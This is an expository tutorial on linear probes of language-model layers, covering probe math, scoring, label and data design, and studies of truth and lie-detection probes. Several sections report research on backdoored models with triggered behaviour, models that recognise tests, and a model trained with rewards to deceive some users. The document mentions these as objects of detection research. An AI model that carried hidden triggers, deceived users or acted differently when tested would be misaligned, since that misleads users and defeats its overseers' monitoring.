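# Linear probing of language-model layers: reading internal state without changing the model

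## What a linear probe is and what it leaves untouched

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, to predict some property of what it is processing. Examples include a word's part of speech, whether a statement is true, and whether the answer the network is about to give will be right. Probing doesn't change the network's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output, so researchers call the network a frozen model. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and is among the field's least computationally demanding and most widely used tools.

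### From text to logits

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. It first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. These numbers are only positions in a list. The model uses each one to look up a vector, an ordered list of numbers learned in training. Every vector has the same length, typically in the thousands for a current model.

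The model carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal traces if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The second, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately.

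Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention update. Applied layer after layer, this makes every hidden state equal to the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. The running sum is called the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace this way of looking at a transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It matters for probing because whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, and because the sum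 has the same length at every depth, so one kind of instrument fits everywhere.

After the last layer, the model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A logit is a weighted sum of the components of the final hidden state, with a separate set of weights for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If YES had a logit of 2, NO had a logit of 1 and these were the only tokens, YES would get a probability of about 0.73. So a language model already ends in a linear classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. A linear probe does the same kind of calculation for a property and at a layer that the researcher chooses.

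### The formula and the fitting

For a yes-or-no property, the probe multiplies each component of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b = w \cdot h + b.$$

The logistic function turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose a hidden state had only three components, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had the weights 1, 0.5 and −2 and the constant 0.3. The score would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the probability about 0.69. For a property with several possible values, the probe has one set of weights per value and applies a softmax to the resulting scores, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses this form.

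The weights $w$ form a vector with as many entries as the hidden state $h$, so they define a direction in the same space, called the probe direction. The score depends only on the position of $h$ along this direction. Two hidden states that differ only at right angles to it get the same score, however large the difference.

Fitting the probe means finding the weights and the constant that make its probabilities agree best with a set of labelled examples. The usual procedure measures the disagreement as a single number, the loss, and computes the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss would change as each adjustable quantity changed. The software then moves every quantity a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A hidden state is calculated from the model's parameters, so the one technical danger to the model is that a carelessly written program would follow the gradient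 back through the layers and adjust the model along with the probe. Alain and Bengio prevent this either with a command that stops the gradient at the hidden state or by declaring the probe's weights and constant to be the only adjustable quantities. Their diagrams mark the connection with the symbol for a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in only one direction.

If the model is already trained, there is an even simpler way to avoid changing it. One can run it over the examples once, save the hidden states to disk and fit the probe to the saved files, so the model isn't running while the probe is fitted. Alain and Bengio did this with an image classifier for speed, because they could run only about 100 images a second through the network but could read about 6,000 a second from disk.

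Linearity also makes a probe simple to fit. The fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Alain and Bengio cited the loss of convexity as a drawback of multi-layer probes. A more flexible probe may also work out the property on its own instead of reading it from the layer. Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, can detect this.

### Scoring the result

A probe's accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly, depends on the score threshold that separates yes from no. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half.

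AUROC measures how often a probe scores a right answer above a wrong one. For example, a probe might give two right answers from a language model scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The probe's accuracy depends on the threshold: it classifies two of the four answers correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and three at 0.3. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score would leave it at 0.75. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe's outputs can be read as probabilities.

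Barez and colleagues recount a case from 2024 in which the figure exceeded 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues probed models with a planted behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as an indication that the year was 2024. Their probe direction was the difference between the average hidden states of two small sets of prompts. In one set, a question about doing something dangerous was answered yes, and in the other it was answered no. None of these prompts needed to contain the trigger or the planted behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the result to the large distance between the triggered and untriggered hidden states, which would make them separable along many directions. A behaviour that changes the hidden states less might be much harder to detect.

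### Reading, steering and fine-tuning

Everything described so far only reads hidden states. The model computes what it would have computed anyway, and the probe works on a copy.

Steering changes hidden states while the model runs. In its simplest form, the researcher picks a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$ and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at some layer. Every later layer then receives a different input, and the output may change. Researchers have used such vectors to make models more or less likely to refuse a request, and Barez and colleagues note that the weights of a trained linear probe can serve as $v$. Steering is an intervention, since it can change the model's behaviour without changing its parameters. The effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

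Fine-tuning is further training, for instance on examples of instructions followed well or on human ratings of the model's answers. It changes the model's parameters, and therefore the hidden states the model computes for any later text.

A linear classifier attached to a layer is a probe only if its loss is not used to train the network. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a 128-layer network that was too deep for ordinary training to work. They attached linear classifiers, identical in form to probes, at every sixteenth layer and added their losses to the network's loss. Gradients from the classifiers then flowed back into the network and made it trainable. Alain and Bengio say explicitly that these classifiers are not probes. They also suggest, but do not pursue, training a network so that some of its layers become useless to linear classifiers, and they note that probing would then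 no longer be non-invasive.

### A thermometer at every layer

Classifiers of this sort are slightly older than the name. Belinkov (2021) dates the first examples to 2015 in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. That year Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, to see how much syntax it had learned without being explicitly taught grammar.

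Alain and Bengio used probes to study depth in image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings at the same time. Each probe was a linear classifier that predicted the network's own target, the category of the image, from one layer's features. In ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error on validation images (images kept apart from those used for fitting) fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, with one small rise along the way from 0.76 to 0.77. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because Alain and Bengio averaged each layer's features over the image to keep the probes manageable, which left the early probes with 256 numbers and the late ones with 2,048. But the general trend recurs in the other networks they trained.

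The trend looks odd from the standpoint of information theory. Let $Y$ be the category, $X$ the image and $A_1, A_2, \dots$ the successive layers, and write $H(Y \mid A)$ for the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $A$ is known. The data processing inequality then states that

$$H(Y \mid X) \le H(Y \mid A_1) \le H(Y \mid A_2) \le \dots$$

Each layer computes its values only from the layer below, so anything that one could work out from layer five, one could also work out from layer four by first applying layer five's calculation. Later layers can therefore lose information about the category but never gain any. Probes on later layers still do better because the information there is in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but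 a person would need to see the picture to recognize the danger in time.

Their experiment with an untrained network supports the same point. They generated inputs of 128 random numbers, with labels that a linear classifier could read off perfectly, and passed them through 32 layers with random weights. The probe error started near zero and climbed towards 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. Yet each layer multiplies its input by a random square matrix and then halves the negative values, and both steps are reversible in exact arithmetic. The numbers in the last layer therefore still fully determined the labels, but a weighted sum of those numbers could no longer recover them.

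A linear probe measures whether a property is present in a form that a linear function can read, so a failed probe does not show that the property is absent. A successful probe also does not show that training put the property there. Alain and Bengio found that probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across the untrained layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits.

In a language model, the inequality applies to the hidden states of all tokens taken together, but researchers usually probe the hidden state of a single token. That state can gain information with depth, because attention brings in information from other tokens. For example, the starting vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence does not depend on what the sentence says, so it cannot hold information about whether the sentence is true. Several layers later, the hidden state at the same position may hold a good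 deal of such information. A probe may therefore improve with depth partly because new information has reached the token, not only because existing information has been rearranged.

### Why a weighted sum should find anything

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that a language model stores many properties, such as whether a statement is true, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. This is far from obvious, because the network contains many nonlinear steps. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every property the network uses corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and in the weak version, some do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the properties the hypothesis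 covers.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) derives linear readability from the design of the transformer. Important steps in a transformer take information out of the residual stream by linear maps, including the final step to the logits and the path by which an attention head copies content from one token to another. Suppose that such a step obtains some property through a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. Two contexts that agree on the property must then give the same sum, however much their hidden states differ at right angles to $w$. Since $w$ comes from the model's fixed parameters, it is the same in every context, so the property must show up in the same part of the space each time, where a probe can find it.

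To test this, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the final linear map. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%, still well above the roughly 1% expected from guessing. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output layer evidently lets the network represent information in forms that a linear probe cannot decode.

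The argument covers less than its title suggests. Its central theorem applies only to properties that a linear step can already decode, so it assumes much of its conclusion. It leaves out the nonlinear calculation that determines which tokens attention draws on, and it does not settle when a property takes up a single direction and when it needs several. The experiment can also be used against the argument, because every layer of an ordinary transformer contains an MLP, and by the same reasoning the middle layers could hold properties for those MLPs in forms that a linear probe would miss.

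Lee and colleagues stress that older proofs, which start from how language models learn to predict the next token, cover only the last layer. In experiments on language models, probes often work best at a middle layer. One study of properties such as truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal found that they worked best at layer 15 of 28. In image classifiers, by contrast, probes improved steadily with depth, which Alain and Bengio explained by the linear classifier at the end of the network. That explanation may not apply to language models, because Alain and Bengio's probes predicted what the last layer had to output, while a language model has to output a next token rather than a label for truthfulness. Lee and colleagues list the question as open.

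The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis also has counterexamples. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. A softmax probe with seven sets of weights could still tell seven points on a circle apart, so whether this counts against "linear representation" depends on the definition, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". Training data also seem to matter. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that a linear map captured relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but failed on rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

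Even when a model stores a property along a direction, a probe may read it along a different one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". A model with two-component hidden states might add (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". The weights (1, −1) then read "cat" perfectly, giving 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one, and the weights (0, 1) read "happy". But adding the cat probe's weights, (1, −1), to steer the model would also lower the reading for "happy". A good direction for reading a feature can therefore be a poor one for steering. Determining whether the model itself uses what a probe finds requires causal tests.

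Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, property and set of data. Their best example is a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues probed the hidden states of a small language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to detect whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move, and a single weighted sum cannot account for that change.

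## Choosing the property, the labels and the test data

In the Othello study, the first probes did poorly because of the choice of labels. A problem is harder to notice when a probe scores almost perfectly on its labels but detects something other than the property they name. This can happen because fitting only finds a direction that separates two groups of texts, and the groups usually differ in several ways.

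Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that a probe meant to detect tests had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark, a standard set of exam-like questions. Several research groups had fitted probes to detect whether a model is processing a test or a request from a real user, which matters because a model that recognises tests might behave differently during them. Their tests usually came from benchmarks and their real requests from chats. Devbunova fitted a probe in the same way to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used another model to rewrite chat messages in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests and missed every test item in conversational form.

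Devbunova then added rewritten chat messages and conversational test items to the training data, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The false-alarm rate fell to 7.2%, and the probe detected all the conversational test items. The second result is weaker than it looks, because each of the four kinds of prompt came from a different source, and the prompts for the final check came from the same pool as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to tell the four kinds apart without detecting testing in general.

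### Stating the property and listing its rivals

The property needs a definition precise enough that someone can check a label and find it wrong. "The model is being honest" is too vague unless honesty is defined. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) restricts truth to whether a declarative factual statement is correct. Under this definition, a model that is asked for a wrong answer and writes that Paris is in Egypt has made a false statement, even though it has complied with the request. A probe for truth and a probe for compliance should therefore give different results for that answer.

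A label can also correctly mark a statement as true or false without matching what the model treats as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of a statement that places the city of Bissau in Congo. The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training would not treat it as either true or false. If the property is what the model treats as true, the researcher has to check the model as well as the facts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues do this by asking the model each question five times in its ordinary role as an assistant and discarding questions on which its answers disagree with the facts.

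The researcher then lists everything else that differs between the groups, such as length, layout, topic, wording and how probable the text is. In Devbunova's raw data, the median benchmark prompt had 248 characters and the median chat message had 113, so a probe could have succeeded by measuring length. Devbunova removed this shortcut by sampling chat messages until their lengths matched those of the benchmark prompts, which left 1,076 of each.

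### Pairs, balance and held-out groups

Matching groups after the fact only removes differences that somebody has thought of. A safer method is to write minimal pairs, examples that are identical except for the property. "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa" differ only in the country. A probe could still learn that sentences about Russia tend to be true, so each country should appear about equally often in true and false statements.

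Classes should be the same size, because a probe that always predicts "true" reaches 90% accuracy on data in which 90% of the statements are true. Variation within a class should be balanced too. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a probe for whether a given arithmetic operator appears among the worked examples in a prompt. The training data had 300 prompts with the operator and 300 without. The positive prompts were split equally among those with the operator in one, two, three or all four of the worked examples. The order of the examples was random, so the probe could not use their position as a cue.

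Having equal numbers of examples in each class doesn't remove a confound. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes fitted to balanced data often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only accompany the concept. The classes also have to be balanced with respect to other features the probe might be using, for instance by including as many true as false statements among the long ones and among the short ones.

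The last step is to decide which examples to hold out for testing. Holding out a random fifth of the rows is usual, but it often makes the test too easy. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found features that track truth within a single topic. After they removed the two directions that carried most of the information about truth from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A random split of the city statements would have hidden this failure because the training and test rows would have shared a topic. Bürger and colleagues therefore trained on equal numbers of statements from all topics but one and tested on the remaining topic. For the same reason, all rows produced from one template or question belong on the same side of the split.

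### Worked example: where cities are

Suppose we want to train a probe to detect whether a statement about a city's location is true. The first two rows below are the obvious training data. The request in the first four rows is to state a fact, as in one of the formats von Klinski and colleagues use.

| Example | True? | City and country associated? | Does what the prompt asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
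| "Krasnodar is in Russia" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Krasnodar is in South Africa" | no | no | no |
| "Krasnodar is not in Russia" | no | yes | no |
| "Krasnodar is not in South Africa" | yes | no | yes |
| Told to answer No to "Is Krasnodar in Russia?", answers "Yes" | yes | yes | no |
| Told to answer No to "Is Krasnodar in Russia?", answers "No" | no | yes | yes |

All three columns agree in the first two rows, so a probe trained only on such data may learn a property the researcher didn't intend, however many examples there are. The third and fourth rows separate truth from association. In plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. In the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is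 not in", even though it makes the sentence false.

Bürger and colleagues describe what negation does to a probe with a simple model of the hidden state:

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state for the dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. If $\mu = 0$, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1)$, true and false affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true and false negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) separates the affirmative statements perfectly, with scores of 2 and −2, but gives every negated statement a score of 0. The weights (1, 0) work for both kinds, but fitting a probe to affirmative statements alone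 doesn't favor them over (1, 1), whereas including negated statements does. In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction that Bürger and colleagues estimated from both kinds had an AUROC of 0.98.

Negation doesn't remove every effect of familiarity. A model's training data may contain much about one city and nothing about another, and a probe with only two classes has to label statements about the unknown city true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add statements about invented places, such as one that locates the city of Staakess in Marbate, and give them a third label, "neither". They found that two-class probes often classify such statements confidently as true or false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes newly invented names from well-known fictional ones. A city from a famous novel is familiar to the model, but a statement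 about its location is not true of the real world. Including both kinds of name helps to separate the model's familiarity with the names from the truth of the statement.

Common belief is harder to separate from truth, because nearly every simple, uncontroversial truth is also widely believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the two. To help separate them, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) include errors that people once accepted in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They caution that their truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely such statements sound. But they also trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that people of an era believed from other falsehoods, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's. This is some evidence that the truth probe was measuring something other than common belief.

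In the first four rows of the table, truth coincides with doing what the prompt asks. The two differ only in the last two rows, and until recently few training sets for truth probes contained examples like those.

### Lie detectors under role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues tested how much this omission matters. They gave three models system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, telling them to play one of 15 characters who reject established facts. Five were real-world types, such as a flat-earther; five were fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five were historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the character without saying how to answer any question. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for 8,916 replies in all. One of the researchers checked by hand that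 the assistant's replies were correct and the character's replies were false.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. They defend this definition on grounds of safety, because a user receives the same false claim whether or not the speaker believes it. One could object that a flat-earther who calls the Earth flat is not lying, but the definition at least makes the labels checkable.

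Von Klinski and colleagues scored eight earlier probes, along with a version of one of them adapted to chat format. On Llama 3.3 70B, six of these nine had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on the replies as the models wrote them. But every false reply followed a character prompt and every true reply followed an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They therefore placed the true and false replies after the same character prompt. They also built a separate test in which telling the truth always conflicts with following the prompt's instructions. For example, one prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are 13 in round brackets and 11 in square brackets.

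| What the probe's training data contrast | Replies as written | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to tell the truth or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
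| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and false replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Statements in chat format plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near zero means the probe ranks the answers almost perfectly in the wrong order. In the last column, eight of the nine earlier probes scored the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the right answer that didn't more than half the time. The ninth probe had ranked the original replies backwards. The pattern is less uniform in other models. On Gemma 3 27B, for instance, the probe fitted to true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.989 on the compliance test.

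Two further tests checked whether probes track truth or some other property. In one, a game rewarded wrong answers until the model gave them a higher probability than right ones. In the other, the prompt gave a character a private false belief, such as that 7 times 6 is 13, but left the character free to answer either way. Results on both tests varied widely between probes.

The new probe in the last row is also linear. It was trained on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, plus questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, like the last two rows of the cities table. The wrong answers in these added examples follow the instruction and are also likely, so the probe can't use compliance or probability as a substitute for truth. It scored 1.000 on the compliance test, compared with 0.105 for essentially the same probe trained without the added examples. The new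 probe also scored at least 0.900 on the characters' replies in all three models, whichever prompt came before them.

As von Klinski and colleagues note, a perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because the probe's training data were designed to remove that confound. The improvement on the characters' replies is better evidence, since none of them were in the training data. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests but fell to 0.171 when both replies followed the same character prompt.

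### When two labels agree on every training example

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training data can make a probe score far below chance. Such a score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. Someone building a truth probe might train it on the ally prompts (the compliant contexts) because the model answers truthfully there.

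On those prompts, however, the correct answer and the answer that the task calls for are always the same. If the model makes no mistakes, its actual output is the same too. Fitting uses only the hidden states and the labels, so it produces the same probe whether the researcher calls the labels "the correct answer" or "what the model will output". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival prompts the correct answer and the called-for answer are opposites, and swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into an incorrectly ordered one. The probe's two AUROCs on rival prompts must therefore add up to 1:

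$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct answer}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{called-for answer}} = 1.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted to ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts. A probe fitted to both kinds of prompt, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so a linear probe could still read the truth from them.

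The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including rival prompts, so the comparison isn't quite even. It may also have detected a copy of the bit, which the prompt states outright. Jayabahu tested this with a version where the model must compute the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe then performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version, so the main result still depends on prompts that state the bit.

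A related problem arises when researchers fit a new probe for every condition they compare. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a range of system prompts and fitted a separate probe to the ally examples under each. The AUROCs on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had inverted the model's representation of truth. Most of this apparent change came from the refitting. A single probe, fitted under one reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under the 14 others. Under one of those prompts, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally example correctly, but on the same rival examples the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

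A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu fitted a probe to the stated bit, and its score fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both kinds of score, with their uncertainties, before concluding that a representation has changed.

Researchers should fit truth probes to compliant and deceptive contexts together where labelled examples of both exist. They should vary the output symbol independently of its meaning, as Jayabahu did by assigning new letters to 0 and 1 in every prompt. They should report deception rates separately for each true answer, because a model that answers "0" to every rival is wrong about half the time even though its answer doesn't depend on the truth. Comparisons between models should allow for differences in chat format, since the third token from the end may play a different role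 in each.

The advice to mix contexts is the hardest to follow, because someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have no labelled examples of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues partly solve this by forcing wrong answers, so that the researcher supplies both the right and the wrong answer. Their method suits a probe that reads an answer after it is complete, but Jayabahu's probes read the hidden state just before the answer.

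### How many examples a comparison needs

Even with well-chosen labels, a difference between two probes may be luck. The standard check for two classifiers on the same test examples is McNemar's test, which ignores every example that both get right or both get wrong. If $n_A$ is the number that only probe A gets right and $n_B$ the number that only probe B gets right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B},$$

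and a value above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. A common approximation for the number of test examples this takes is $7.85\,q/d^2$, where $d$ is the difference in accuracy and $q$ is the share of examples on which exactly one probe is right. If $q$ is 15%, a difference of five percentage points takes about 470 examples and a difference of two points about 2,900.

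Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated statistical power by repeatedly drawing samples from the test data and counting how often the difference came out significant. Their models are now old, but the results give a rough idea of how many test examples are needed. A sample of 256 was enough to tell BERT, an early language model, from a deliberately damaged copy, with a gap of roughly 13 points. Telling BERT from a set of fixed word vectors on verb tense, where the gap was about three points, took more than 1,024 examples, and 4,096 were enough. Some 16,400 were still too few to detect a gap of about one point between a linear probe and a small neural network, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that there might be no difference to find.

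One proposed way to choose the size of the training set is to run a small pilot and measure the accuracy gap between the two probes being compared. A formula from learning theory then gives the number of training examples at which each probe's accuracy should be within half that gap of the best achievable. For a gap of 13 points, the formula gives about 22,000 examples.

This figure is a rule of thumb at best, because its formula undercounts the possible probes. A probe with $D$ weights and a constant, each stored in 32 bits, can take $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ forms, but Zhu and colleagues use $2^{32} \times (D+1)$, which is much smaller. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the correct count would make the recommendation about 350 times larger, far more than their own simulations suggest is necessary. Running a pilot and simulating statistical power is the more useful part of their method.

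These calculations all assume independent examples. Ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten different questions. Similarly, a study that holds out whole topics gets only one test of generalisation to new topics from each topic. Bürger and colleagues had thousands of statements but only six topics.

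## Extracting hidden states and fitting the probe

After labeling the examples and setting some aside for testing, the researcher runs the frozen model over every example and saves the hidden states. For each layer, this gives a table with one row per example and one column per component of the hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, saving one token per example at every layer takes about 260 megabytes for 1,000 examples. Saving 200 tokens per example would take about 52 gigabytes, so researchers usually decide in advance which tokens to keep.

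### Which token to read

In a model that generates text, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the choice of position limits what a probe can detect. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the question but hasn't written anything. A probe there can predict that the answer is likely to be wrong, but can't take into account which answer the model then writes. At the answer token, the state also reflects the answer, so a probe can assess the specific answer the model wrote. For longer answers, researchers often average the hidden states over all the answer's tokens. This avoids relying on a single position, but if the answer's only error is a wrong date, the average mixes the few states that reflect the error with many that don't.

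*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) probes hidden states at several positions in the same multiple-choice question to test for two different properties. Probes at each option's tokens test whether the hidden state there already indicates that the option is correct. Probes just before the answer test whether the state already contains the winning option and its letter.

It helps if the chosen token is identical in every example. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, read the hidden state at the full stop that ends each statement. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that in one dataset a probe could do well at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing by detecting punctuation. The probe used the last token, which was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space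 in the human texts.

A researcher can also let the fitting decide which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a probe with two fitted vectors, $q$ and $v$:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}}.$$

The vector $v$ scores each token as an ordinary probe would, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. This is useful when the relevant token may be anywhere in the text. However, the probe has twice as many weights to fit, and its score is no longer a linear function of the hidden states.

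### Standardising and fitting

Some components of a hidden state vary far more than others. The usual remedy is to subtract each component's mean $\mu_j$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The mean and standard deviation used to standardise each component must come from the training examples alone, because otherwise information about the test examples leaks into the fit. Standardising puts all components on the same scale, but it also magnifies components that barely vary and may contain mostly noise. Poulis and colleagues only subtract the mean.

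Logistic regression then looks for the weights and the constant that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and $p_i$ is the probe's probability for example $i$. A positive example adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1, so confident errors cost the most.

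The last term, the L2 penalty, increases the loss when weights are large. It is needed because hidden states often have more components than there are training examples. With 800 examples and 4,096 components, some weighted sum will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Doubling all the weights of such a probe would bring its probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and lower the first term, so without the penalty no set of weights would minimize the loss.

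A small $\lambda$ lets the probe use fine differences between the classes, including accidental ones. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink and the probe direction approaches the difference between the average positive and negative states. This makes the probe more stable but less able to correct for components that vary together. Since nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance, Kantamneni and colleagues try ten values of $1/\lambda$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{5}$.

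### Choosing the layer and penalty without the test set

Researchers typically fit a probe for each combination of layer and penalty value and keep the best one. If they choose it by its test score, that score will be too high.

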